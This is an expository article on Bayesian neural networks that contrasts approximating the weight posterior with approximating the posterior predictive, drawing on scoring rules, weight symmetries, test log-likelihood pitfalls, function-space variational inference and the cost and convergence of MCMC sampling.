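# Approximating the Posterior Predictive Instead of the Weight Posterior in Bayesian Neural Networks

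## Weight posteriors, predictive distributions and measures of a good forecast

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn its input into its output, instead of one fitted value for each weight. When the training data only loosely determine the weights, the distribution is broad and the network's predictions are more uncertain. This uncertainty matters when someone has to act on a prediction and needs to know how far off it might be. Magris and Iosifidis (2022), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, list medicine, finance, fraud detection and engineering among the fields of application, but add that these networks are still used infrequently because they are hard to fit.

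Most methods for fitting Bayesian neural networks approximate the distribution over the weights, but hardly anyone wants the weights for their own sake. A hospital that forecasts how long a patient will stay, for example, wants a distribution over days. In *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026) therefore skip the weight distribution and approximate the distribution over the outcome directly. Doing so can save computation, and some versions can improve the forecasts, but it can also change what the resulting distribution means.

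### From a prior on the weights to a distribution over outcomes

A regression network predicts a number. Write x for the input, y for the outcome and θ for all the weights together. For a given θ the network computes a function f_θ(x), and the usual model adds Gaussian noise to it:

p(y|x,θ) = N(y; f_θ(x), σ²).

The noise variance σ² can be a constant, or the network can have a second output that predicts it for each input. Given a training set D of n pairs (x_i, y_i), the product of these densities over the pairs is the likelihood p(D|θ), which measures how well the weights θ account for the data. The prior p(θ) is a distribution that the modeller picks before seeing the data, most often a Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' rule combines the two:

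p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D|θ) p(θ) dθ.

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) point out in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that ordinary training with a penalty on large squared weights finds only the highest point of the weight posterior.

To forecast a new outcome at input x, one averages the forecasts of all possible weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior density:

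p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ.

The posterior predictive averages the network's predictions over the posterior distribution of its weights. Blundell and colleagues liken it to an ensemble of uncountably many networks. The plug-in predictive is an alternative that needs less computation, because it uses one fitted setting of the weights as if it were the true one.

For a linear model with Gaussian noise of known variance and a Gaussian prior, both integrals have closed forms. The log posterior is quadratic in θ, so the posterior and the predictive are both Gaussian. Adding a hidden layer makes the output a nonlinear function of the weights, so the squared errors are no longer quadratic in θ, and the posterior can be skewed and have many separate peaks. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the function unchanged, so each peak has many exact copies. In general there is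 no formula for the normalising constant p(D). Computing it numerically on a grid is also impractical because the integral has as many dimensions as there are weights, as Magris and Iosifidis note. With ten points per weight, even a tiny network of a thousand weights would need 10^1000 evaluations.

The predictive looks far more manageable. For a single outcome it is a curve over one number, and one could draw it on a napkin. But its height at each y is an integral over all the weights, taken against the very posterior that has no formula. The same difficulty shows if one writes the predictive as a ratio:

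p(y|x,D) = p(D with the pair (x,y) added) / p(D).

Both the numerator and the denominator are intractable normalising constants. Still, the ratio shows that the weight posterior is only one way to obtain the predictive, and a method that gets the ratio right in another way forecasts this outcome equally well.

### Four standard approximations

The Laplace approximation finds a peak of the posterior and centers a Gaussian on it. The Gaussian's covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at that peak, so a sharply curved peak gives a narrow Gaussian. The method needs only one trained network, but the Gaussian is symmetric even if the true posterior is not, and it covers only one peak.

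Variational inference approximates the weight posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions q, often an independent Gaussian for each weight. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence, ∫ q(θ) log[q(θ)/p(θ|D)] dθ, which is zero when the two distributions agree. The unknown p(D) only adds a constant, so gradient descent can minimize the divergence without computing p(D). According to *Predictive variational inference* (Lai, Linero and Yao, 2024), the resulting approximation typically understates the spread of the posterior.

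Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the space of weights, designed so that the long-run share of time spent in each region equals its posterior probability. Because it is exact in the limit, it is the natural reference on small problems. For example, *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) uses 100,000 draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a version that guides the walk with gradients, as a substitute for the true posterior.

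To build a deep ensemble, one trains the same network several times, typically five, from different random starting weights and averages the predictions. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) found in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that ensembles performed best among several methods in small synthetic comparisons. It is less clear whether ensembles count as Bayesian, and Magris and Iosifidis exclude them from their survey as non-Bayesian.

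The Laplace approximation, variational inference and MCMC all approximate the posterior over weights. Making a forecast from that posterior usually requires running the network once for each of many sampled weight settings, which is slow.

### Noise and ignorance in the predictive variance

The spread of the posterior predictive has two sources, and the law of total variance separates them:

Var(y|x,D) = E[σ²_θ(x)] + Var[f_θ(x)],

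where σ²_θ(x) is the noise variance at input x under weights θ, and the expectation and the variance on the right both run over the weight posterior. The average noise variance is the aleatoric part: it would remain even if someone handed over the right function. The variance of the predicted means is the epistemic part, which comes from not knowing the weights and shrinks with more training data.

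Valdenegro-Toro derives the same split for an ensemble, where a few networks replace the integral. Suppose three networks predict means of 4, 5 and 6 for some input, with noise variances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The average noise variance is 1, the variance of the means is 2/3, and the total variance is about 1.67. If more data brought all three means to 5 without changing the noise estimates, the variance of the means would fall to zero and the total would fall to 1.

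This formula splits the variance that the model assigns, which need not match the model's errors. Valdenegro-Toro classifies misspecification, where no setting of the weights gives the true distribution of the data, as epistemic uncertainty. That is reasonable as a definition, but the epistemic term in the formula does not measure misspecification. For example, when a straight line is fitted to a curve with enough data, all the plausible lines agree and the variance of the means goes to zero, but the line is still wrong. If the noise variance is also free to vary, the aleatoric term includes part of the misfit as though it were noise. The aleatoric term is also estimated from data, and Valdenegro-Toro warns against trusting it at inputs outside the range of the training set.

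### The mean of a normal distribution

One case is simple enough to solve completely. Let the "network" have a single weight μ and predict that constant whatever the input. There are n observations with known noise variance σ², and the prior on μ is flat. The posterior density is then proportional to exp(−n(μ − ȳ)²/2σ²), where ȳ is the average of the observations, so

p(μ|D) = N(ȳ, σ²/n).

A new outcome is μ plus fresh noise. The two are independent and normal, so their variances add:

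p(y|D) = N(ȳ, σ²(1 + 1/n)).

The plug-in predictive distribution replaces μ with ȳ, which gives N(ȳ, σ²). It includes the aleatoric variance σ² but omits the epistemic variance σ²/n.

With n = 4, the exact predictive variance is 1.25σ², so the standard deviation is about 12% larger than the plug-in one. With n = 20, the variance is 1.05σ² and the standard deviation is about 2.5% larger. Over many repetitions of the whole exercise, the plug-in 95% interval, ȳ ± 1.96σ, would contain the new outcome 92.0% of the time for n = 4 and 94.4% of the time for n = 20. The exact 95% predictive interval would contain it 95% of the time in both cases.

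These shortfalls are small because the example has only one unknown, but real models have more. In a linear regression with p coefficients and a flat prior, the epistemic variance averages σ²p/n over the training inputs, and it can be much larger at inputs far from them. With 50 coefficients and 100 observations, it adds an average of half the noise variance at the training inputs. A network can easily have more weights than observations, in which case the formula no longer applies and the prior considerably affects the width of the predictive distribution.

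### What makes a forecast good

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated probability. About 90% of a method's 90% intervals should contain the outcome. Calibration is the broader term for agreement between stated probabilities and what happens.

Good coverage is not enough by itself. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, demonstrated this with simulated weather forecasts. At each of 10,000 time steps, the state of the atmosphere μ_t comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome then comes from N(μ_t, 1). An ideal forecaster observes μ_t and issues N(μ_t, 1). A climatological forecaster ignores μ_t and always issues the long-run distribution, N(0, 2).

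| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Coverage does not distinguish the climatological forecaster from the ideal one. Their intervals are similar in width here only because the state varies so little. If the state had a standard deviation of 10, the climatological intervals would be 33 units wide and the ideal forecaster's 3.3, with coverage still at 90% for both. The climatological forecast would still be perfectly calibrated, but its intervals would be too wide to help someone decide whether to take a coat.

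It lacks sharpness, the concentration of the forecast distribution, which one can measure by the width of its intervals. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it is valuable only when they are calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

The two scores in the table combine both concerns in one number, and for both of them lower is better. The log score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the density that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the cumulative distribution function F of the forecast with a step at the outcome:

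CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz = E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|,

where Y and Y′ are independent draws from the forecast. The second form is handy when the forecast is a bag of samples. It also shows that for a point forecast the CRPS is just the absolute error, in the units of the outcome.

Both scores are strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain the term by treating the score as a penalty. A forecaster who believes that the outcome follows a distribution Q minimizes the expected penalty only by reporting Q. Deliberately overstating or understating the uncertainty therefore raises the penalty the forecaster expects.

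The log score and the CRPS differ in how heavily they penalise a bad miss. For a Gaussian forecast with standard deviation 1, an outcome 5 units from the centre gives a log score of 13.4 and a CRPS of 4.4. At 10 units, the log score is 50.9 and the CRPS is 9.4. A few outliers can therefore dominate an average log score. A weakness of the CRPS is that noisier observations carry more weight in the average, which matters when the noise varies across inputs. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasts in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. Anyone claiming that one method beats another therefore needs to say which score they used.

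Scores can also be rather insensitive to intervals that are too narrow. In the normal-mean example, the plug-in predictive has a worse expected log score than the exact one by ½[1/n − log(1 + 1/n)], which is 0.013 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 4 and 0.0006 for n = 20. A loss of three percentage points of coverage at n = 4 would be easy to miss in a table of average log scores.

### Three meanings of "targeting the predictive"

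Researchers who target the predictive distribution differ in which distribution they mean. Rodemann and colleagues want the exact Bayesian p(y|x,D) under a given prior and likelihood and propose a new way to approximate it, so their method succeeds if its result is close to the integral. Lai and colleagues give up the Bayesian posterior as a goal and look for whatever distribution over the weights makes the averaged forecast best. In the normal-mean example, suppose the model assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 and the true value is 2. As n grows, the standard deviation of the exact Bayesian predictive converges to 1, which is too narrow. The method of Lai and colleagues keeps a standard deviation of √3 on μ, so the averaged forecast has the correct standard deviation of 2. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) has the same aim. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) goes further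 and does without a prior on the weights. The modeller begins with predictive distributions for the observations not yet seen and simulates those observations to obtain the uncertainty about any quantity of interest. The three aims can coincide. By a theorem of Doob, predictive distributions that come from Bayes' rule lead back to the ordinary posterior, and with a correct model the method of Lai and colleagues converges to the true parameter, as Bayesian inference does. Under misspecification the targets differ, so evidence that a method reaches one of them is not evidence that it reaches another.

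## How errors in the weights and errors in the predictions come apart

### What the exact predictive is best at

In 1975, the statistician John Aitchison gave the classic reason for wanting the exact posterior predictive. Suppose the model and the prior are right, and a forecaster has seen the data D but does not know θ. If outcomes follow p(y|θ) and the forecaster issues a distribution Q, then KL(p(y|θ)‖Q) is how much worse the forecaster's log score is, on average, than that of someone who knows θ. Averaging this difference over the weight posterior gives the loss the forecaster should expect, and Aitchison proved that the posterior predictive minimizes it.

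Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, give a proof that amounts to splitting the expected loss in two:

∫ KL(p(y|θ)‖Q) p(θ|D) dθ = ∫ KL(p(y|θ)‖p(y|D)) p(θ|D) dθ + KL(p(y|D)‖Q).

The first term on the right is the mutual information between the weights and the next outcome. It does not depend on Q, so no choice of forecast can reduce it. The second term is zero only if Q is the posterior predictive.

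In the normal-mean example with n = 4, the unavoidable part of the loss is ½ log 1.25, or 0.112 nats. The plug-in predictive has an expected loss of 0.125 nats, which is higher by the 0.013 nats found earlier. It does worse than the posterior predictive whatever the true μ is, because the average squared error of ȳ is always σ²/n. Kuboki, citing Aitchison, notes that the same often happens in other models when the prior is vague.

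The result depends on the model and the prior being right, as Lai and colleagues stress. The equation itself is algebra and holds for any model, but if no setting of θ gives the true distribution, an average over the p(y|θ) is a poor guide to the loss in the real world. A forecaster who believes the model expects the next outcome to follow p(y|D), so reporting p(y|D) is also best under every other strictly proper score, including the CRPS. Lai and colleagues' warning that the optimality typically fails for other divergences is therefore a little too pessimistic, although it does fail when the arguments of the KL divergence are swapped. In the normal-mean example, the forecast that minimizes the average of KL(Q‖p(y|θ)) is the plug-in predictive.

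The second term of the equation also gives a reason to approximate the posterior predictive instead of the weight posterior. Suppose we replace the weight posterior with an approximation q(θ), and let q(y|x) be the forecast we get by averaging over q(θ). The replacement increases the expected loss by KL(p(y|x,D)‖q(y|x)). This increase depends on q(θ) only through the forecast, so a q(θ) that approximates the weight posterior very badly could still add no loss.

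### Good weights are enough

Accuracy does carry over in the other direction. Imagine drawing a setting of the weights and then drawing an outcome from the network with those weights. One can take the weights from q(θ) or from the exact posterior, but the second step is the same in both cases. The KL divergence between the two versions of the whole procedure is therefore just the divergence between the weight distributions. One can also compute it in the opposite order, with the outcomes first and then the weights given the outcome:

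KL(q(θ)‖p(θ|D)) = KL(q(y|x)‖p(y|x,D)) + E[KL(q(θ|y)‖p(θ|D,y))].

In the last term, both weight distributions are conditioned on the additional outcome y. That term cannot be negative, so the divergence between the predictives is at most the divergence between the weight distributions. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which transforming two random variables in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020, *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*).

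By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a KL divergence of d nats differ by at most √(d/2) in the probability they assign to any event. If the divergence between the weight distributions is 0.02 nats, an interval with 90% probability under the approximate predictive has at least 80% under the exact one. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, the divergence would have to be no more than 0.0002 nats, which is hard to achieve in a large network. If the weights are independent under both distributions, their divergences add up, so a million weights that are each off by 0.0001 nats give a total of 100 nats. The bound is then greater than 1 and guarantees nothing, although the approximate predictive may still be close to the exact one.

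Variational inference minimizes KL(q(θ)‖p(θ|D)), which bounds the KL divergence between the predictives with the approximate predictive first. The expected loss in log score is the divergence with the exact predictive first. KL(p(θ|D)‖q(θ)) bounds this second divergence, but variational inference does not minimize it.

### Billions of copies of one function

Hidden units are the clearest example of how large errors in the weights can leave the predictions unchanged. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) defines a weight-space symmetry as a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. Swapping two hidden units, as described earlier, is one such symmetry. If the units use the tanh function, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit, including its bias, is another, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

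A layer of M tanh units therefore has M! orderings and 2^M patterns of signs, or M!·2^M equivalent settings of the weights. For 10 units that is 3,628,800 × 1,024, about 3.7 billion. The usual Gaussian prior has the same density at all of these settings, and the likelihood has the same value, so the posterior has the same shape around each.

Now suppose that the posterior consists of K such copies, far enough apart not to overlap, and that q matches one of them perfectly. Within that copy, the density of q is K times the posterior density, because the posterior divides its probability equally among the copies. The log ratio of the densities is then log K wherever q has any probability, and

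KL(q(θ)‖p(θ|D)) = log K.

For 10 units this is 22 nats. The predictive error is exactly zero, since all the copies describe the same distribution over functions. If the arguments were swapped and q gave the other copies no probability, the divergence between the weight distributions would be infinite.

| Tanh network | Equivalent weight settings | KL divergence from covering one copy | Predictive error |
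|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 3.7 × 10⁹ | 22 nats | 0 |
| Three hidden layers of 16 units | 2.6 × 10⁵⁴ | 125 nats | 0 |
| One hidden layer of 128 units | 1.3 × 10²⁵⁴ | 585 nats | 0 |

The counts for the two larger networks come from *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023). The paper also proves that if the prior gives equivalent weight settings the same density, integrating over a single representative of each group and multiplying by the number of copies recovers the full posterior predictive. For MCMC the copies are mostly a nuisance, because a chain wastes computing time when it visits them, as *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) points out.

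Missing a peak can harm the predictions when that peak represents a different function. Wiese and colleagues sampled the posterior of a network with three hidden units and mapped all the equivalent weight settings onto one another. On one synthetic dataset, a single peak remained, so a method that covers one peak would have missed nothing. On another, three peaks remained, each a different curve through the data. If three such functions are equally probable, an approximation that finds only one of them has a KL divergence of log 3, or 1.1 nats, plus whatever the equivalent copies contribute. At inputs where the three curves are far apart, its 90% intervals would contain the outcome about 30% of the time, even if the model is right. The size of the divergence therefore doesn't show whether the predictions are harmed, since 1.1 nats can ruin a forecast while 585 nats do no harm.

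The copies can still harm the fit when their peaks are close together. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) argues that they should not, because one peak contains all the information of its copies and minimizing KL(q‖p) encourages q to settle on one peak. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, found that whether q does so depends on the distance between the peaks. They fitted a single Gaussian to an equal mixture of two Gaussians, each with standard deviation 1. The fit settled on one of the two centers when they were more than about 5 units apart. At smaller distances, it landed halfway between them and was wider than either Gaussian.

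A network whose weights are halfway between those of two good networks may predict badly. Gelberg and colleagues used a network with two weights, f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They generated data from α|x|, so the two best settings are (α, −α) and (−α, α). The midpoint, (0, 0), predicts zero everywhere.

As a remedy, Gelberg and colleagues average q over all its permuted copies. They prove that this improves the variational objective by the mutual information between the choice of copy and the weights, which is at most the log of the number of copies. Averaging a fixed q does not change the predictions, because a permuted network is the same function, so it helps only because training with the new objective leads to a different q. At α = 0.2 it reduced the mean squared error of the two-weight network from 0.18 to 0.12, though the results varied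 by more than that between random seeds. On handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 95.43% to 95.55% with 30 hidden units and hardly at all with 5. In these tests, then, the harm to predictions was small. Gelberg and colleagues expect it to grow with width, because they prove that in wide networks each setting of the weights has an equivalent one relatively close by. But the fit depends on the distance compared with the spread of each peak, and the theorem does not cover that spread.

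### A better score from a worse posterior

If good predictions do not require an accurate weight posterior, a good predictive score should not count as evidence of one. Yet researchers have often treated it as evidence when comparing approximate inference methods by test log-likelihood, the average log predictive density of held-out outcomes. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) showed that this can be badly misleading, using models simple enough for the exact posterior to be known.

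The first experiment used 100 inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The outcome at x had mean x and variance 1 + log(1 + eˣ), so the noise grew with x. The model was a straight line, fitted under the false assumption that the noise variance was always 1. Variational inference approximated the exact posterior very closely. The 2-Wasserstein distance between the two, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, was about 0.0001.

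Deshpande and colleagues then spoiled the approximation on purpose, multiplying its variance by 5, 10, 15 and 30. Each step took it further from the exact posterior, and each raised the log-likelihood on 10,000 test points. The exact posterior's 95% interval for the slope was [0.63, 1.07]. For the approximation with the best score, it was [−0.29, 1.99]. Someone using the first interval would conclude that x is related to y, and someone using the second would not. (The true slope is 1.)

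The score improves because the extra uncertainty about the line makes up for noise that the model left out. The true noise variance averages about 1.8 over the inputs, but the exact predictive variance averages only 1.02. The width of the last interval implies that the most inflated approximation adds about 0.68 to the model's noise variance, for a total of 1.68.

The exact posterior is an imperfect standard when the model is wrong, and its interval for the slope is too narrow here. The usual correction for uneven noise would make the interval about 40% wider, which would still leave zero well outside it. The best-scoring interval is more than five times as wide as the exact posterior's, so it describes the uncertainty about the slope no better.

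Deshpande and colleagues also tested a more realistic case than multiplying a variance by 30, in which a method is tuned on held-out data. They used SWAG, which runs gradient descent around the best-fitting weights and fits a Gaussian to the weights it visits. A higher learning rate spreads those weights further apart. They fitted a straight line to 500 points from a curve and chose among five learning rates by test log-likelihood. The highest learning rate scored best, but its approximation was the furthest from the exact posterior. The interval for the slope widened from [−1.96, −1.79] to [−4.46, 0.74], which again includes zero.

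This can happen even when the model is correct. In a third experiment, only ten data points were drawn from a straight line, with exactly the noise that the model assumed. Multiplying the variance of the variational approximation by 4 or 5 still gave a clearly better test log-likelihood than the exact posterior, though inflating it further eventually made the score worse. Aitchison's result allows this because it concerns the average over all parameter values that are plausible under the posterior. A single dataset has one true set of parameter values, and an approximation can happen to put more probability near them than the exact posterior does. The prior also contributed. It was centred on zero, with slope and intercept strongly correlated, and only about 2.5% of draws from it are as unusual as the true values, −2 and −1.

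With plenty of test data, test log-likelihood shows how close a forecast is to the true distribution of outcomes. It does not measure how close the forecast is to the exact Bayesian predictive, let alone how close the approximate weight posterior is to the exact one. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that with a correct model and enough training data, the exact predictive approaches the true distribution, so a forecast's distances from the two become similar. To check a posterior approximation, they suggest testing it on models with a known posterior or comparing it with a long MCMC run, among other options.

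Different measures of predictive error can also rank models differently. In another experiment by Deshpande and colleagues, a model with the right mean but the wrong noise shape had a root mean squared error of 1.000, against 1.025 for a model with a slightly wrong mean and the right noise shape. The second model had the better log score, 1.389 against 1.420 (lower is better).

Someone who only wants forecasts from a neural network has little reason to worry about intervals for its parameters. A single weight in a large network means nothing by itself, and sign-flip symmetry makes even its sign uninformative. For this user, the inflated approximations were an improvement. But they can mislead someone who wants to know where the uncertainty comes from. In the first experiment, the epistemic variance averages about 0.02 under the exact posterior and about 0.68 under the best-scoring approximation.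 Someone relying on the second figure would expect more data to make the forecasts much sharper, when nearly all of that variance is noise. A distribution that scores well on individual outcomes can therefore be a poor guide to whether more data is worth collecting.

### Distributions over functions as a middle way

A network's weights determine the function it computes, which in turn determines the distribution of the outcome at each input. A distribution over functions does not distinguish between copies of a network with relabeled hidden units, but it retains how predictions at different inputs vary together. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between two distributions over functions is at most the divergence between the underlying weight distributions, and at least the divergence between the resulting predictives at any one input. In the example with 10 tanh units, the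 divergence between the distributions over functions is zero.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, took this as their target. Ordinary variational inference maximizes the expected log-likelihood of the data minus the KL divergence from q to the prior over weights. Sun and colleagues replaced the second part with a divergence between distributions over functions:

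E[log p(D|f)] − KL(q(f)‖p(f)).

The distribution q(f) still comes from a network with random weights, but those weights don't need a prior. The prior can instead be a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. This lets the modeler directly specify properties of the function, such as smoothness or periodicity. On a cubic curve with 20 training points, ordinary variational inference over the weights gave drastically different predictions for networks of different sizes. The function-space version gave consistent predictions across the larger networks.

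A function has infinitely many values, but Sun and colleagues proved that the divergence between two distributions over functions equals the largest divergence (strictly, the supremum) between their distributions of function values at any finite set of inputs. They first tried to search for the worst set during training, but the search tended to pick inputs close to the training data, which left the network unconstrained by the prior elsewhere. They instead used a random set that mixes training inputs with points from the region where they wanted predictions. If the set includes all the training inputs, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the divergence from the exact posterior at every input in the set. This guarantee did not apply in practice because they used only a small batch of the training data at each step.

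The supremum can also be infinite, as Sun and colleagues warned. If it is infinite for every q, the objective cannot be used to choose between them. Burt and colleagues proved that the supremum is infinite for almost any ordinary neural network when the prior is a Gaussian process, unless the process has only finitely many degrees of freedom. They proved the same for two ReLU networks with one hidden layer each and different widths.

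Cinquin and Bamler (2024) explain in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* that the KL divergence can be infinite because of a mismatch in dimension. The network in the normal-mean example has one weight and predicts that weight's value at every input. Its values at any two inputs are therefore equal, so they lie on a line when plotted against each other. If the prior makes the two values independent and normal, that line has probability zero under the prior. The KL divergence is then infinite, because q puts all its probability where the prior puts none. A network with 1,000 weights has the same problem at a suitable set of 1,001 inputs.

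Predictions can be good even when the KL divergence between functions is infinite. Burt and colleagues note that models with finitely many parameters can approximate Gaussian processes well. They still consider the predictive a sensible target, but they object to measuring the distance to it with this divergence. KL divergence between functions can exaggerate an error that hardly matters for prediction, just as KL divergence between weights does.

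Using small sets of inputs, as Sun and colleagues did, keeps the objective finite but makes the penalty too weak. Burt and colleagues measured this effect in Bayesian linear regression, where each setting of the weights gives a different function and the exact posterior is known. The divergence over functions there equals the divergence over weights, so a method working with functions should find the same answer as one working with weights. All the approximate versions overfitted to some degree, and the version that drew a new random set of inputs at each step came closest to the exact posterior. Adding the gradient approximation that Sun and colleagues needed made the match worse, and much worse on two of the three real datasets shown.

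Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoid an infinite divergence by using the prior over functions that a prior on the same network's weights produces. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the distributions over functions is then finite whenever the divergence between the distributions over weights is. To compute it, they replace the network with its linear approximation around the mean weights, which makes the function values at any finite set of inputs jointly Gaussian. They estimate the supremum over such sets by taking the largest value over a few random ones, which they admit is crude. Cinquin and Bamler object that using a prior on weights gives up much of the attraction of working with functions, since the modeller again has to express beliefs through weights. They also report that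 rounding errors can bring the instability back.

Cinquin and Bamler keep the Gaussian process prior and change the divergence. They use the same linear approximation but add a small constant γ to the variances of both distributions, which is much like comparing the functions after adding a little noise to each. The divergence is then finite for any γ above zero, and one can estimate it from random inputs with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of inputs. But the objective no longer leads to the Bayesian posterior. For the one-weight network, with a standard normal distribution for the weight and for each of the two prior values, adding 0.01 to the variances gives a divergence of about 2.0 nats, and adding 0.0001 gives about 4.3. The divergence keeps growing as γ approaches zero, so the choice of γ partly determines how strongly the prior influences the network.

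## Sampling weights and averaging their predictions

The standard way to forecast with a Bayesian neural network does not need a divergence between functions. One draws S settings of the weights, θ_1 to θ_S, from the weight posterior or an approximation to it, runs the network with each, and averages the S predictive densities:

p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y|x,θ_s).

*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) describes this Monte Carlo average as the simplest and most general approximation to the posterior predictive. With Gaussian noise, the average is a mixture of S Gaussians, one per sampled network. Any method that approximates the predictive directly has to compete with this average on accuracy or compute.

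### How the error falls with more draws

If the draws come from the exact posterior, the average of p(y|x,θ) over S draws is an unbiased estimate of the posterior predictive density at every y. Its standard error is the standard deviation of p(y|x,θ) across posterior draws, divided by √S, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many draws.

In the normal-mean example with n = 4 and σ = 1, the standard error of the estimated predictive density at its center is 4.5% of the density with 10 draws and 0.45% with 1,000. Three units from the center, it is 49% with 10 draws and 4.9% with 1,000. The relative error is larger in the tails because most of the density there comes from the few draws whose μ lies toward that tail.

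These errors worsen the log score on average, because underestimating a density lowers the score more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. If both the noise and the predicted mean are Gaussian, the expected loss is roughly r/(2S) nats, where r is the epistemic variance divided by the noise variance. With n = 4, r is 0.25, so averaging S = 10 draws loses about 0.012 nats compared with the exact predictive. The plug-in predictive loses 0.013 nats and runs the network only once. With n = 20, it takes about 40 draws to match the plug-in predictive. The losses are tiny here, but averaging a handful of draws can be worse than ignoring the uncertainty about the weights.

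Users typically average the predictions from only 10 to 30 weight samples, according to Kristiadi, Eschenhagen and Hennig (2022) in *Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They tried 100 samples on an easy problem, estimating the probability of one of two classes when the network's raw output is Gaussian. For the worst combination of mean and variance, the estimate was off by 0.18. Errors that large are rare, since the standard error of a probability estimated from 100 samples is at most 0.05, but a system that makes many forecasts will sometimes make unusually large errors.

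The 1/√S rule also assumes independent draws. Successive states of a Markov chain are correlated, so the error depends instead on the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. This can be far below S. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026) ran one sampler on a regression network with 5,852 parameters, and thousands of draws had an effective sample size of only 70 to 170.

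### The cost of 10,000 networks

If we run 10 Markov chains and keep 1,000 draws of the weights from each, every prediction takes 10,000 runs of the network. At one millisecond per run, that is ten seconds, or one second if the runs are split across ten processors.

Storage depends on the size of the network. A regression network with five inputs and three hidden layers of 16 units has fewer than 700 weights. At four bytes per weight, all 10,000 copies fit in under 30 megabytes. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has 11.2 million weights, so 10,000 copies would take up about 450 gigabytes. A deep ensemble of ten such classifiers needs 450 megabytes and ten runs per prediction.

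### Chains that agree on predictions but not on weights

All this assumes that the chains actually sample the posterior. To check this, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's machine-learning chips, computing every gradient from the full training set. The runs took more than 60 million passes through the data. The tasks included classifying images (CIFAR-10), sorting film reviews into positive and negative (IMDB) and regression.

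To check for convergence, they used R̂, a statistic that compares several chains. If W is the average variance within a chain and B is the variance of the chains' means, R̂ is approximately √(1 + B/W), which is close to 1 when the chains agree. A common threshold, 1.1, is fairly lenient, since chains still pass when the standard deviation of their means is almost half the within-chain standard deviation.

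Izmailov and colleagues computed R̂ for the predictions on test data as well as the weights. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predictions on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, but very large for some of the weights.

Part of the difference comes from chains that explore different copies of the same peak. Networks with more units than they need also have a continuous kind of freedom. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, illustrate it with a linear network of M hidden units:

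f(x) = (w₁₁w₂₁ + … + w₁_M w₂_M) x.

The network has 2M weights, but they affect the output only through the slope in parentheses. Suppose the data fix the slope at exactly β, and the prior makes the weights independent normals with mean 0 and variance τ². Under the posterior, each weight still has mean 0 and a variance close to τ², and the two weights of a unit have a covariance of β/M. With 100 units and a slope of 1, that covariance is 0.01. The posterior distribution of each weight by itself is therefore almost the same as its prior, even though the data determine the slope exactly.

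R̂ for the weights is therefore hard to interpret. In *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical software Stan, one contributor points out that randomly relabeling the hidden units between draws, a legitimate MCMC move, could easily make R̂ look misleadingly good. The contributor still takes the large values as a sign that the chains did not find paths between separate regions of the posterior.

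Agreement among the chains' predictions is more useful to a forecaster, but it does not prove that the chains have covered the posterior, because they could all have missed the same region. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) warn in *Position* that checks on predictions can favor chains that are misleadingly uniform, and they consider good convergence checks for these networks an open problem.

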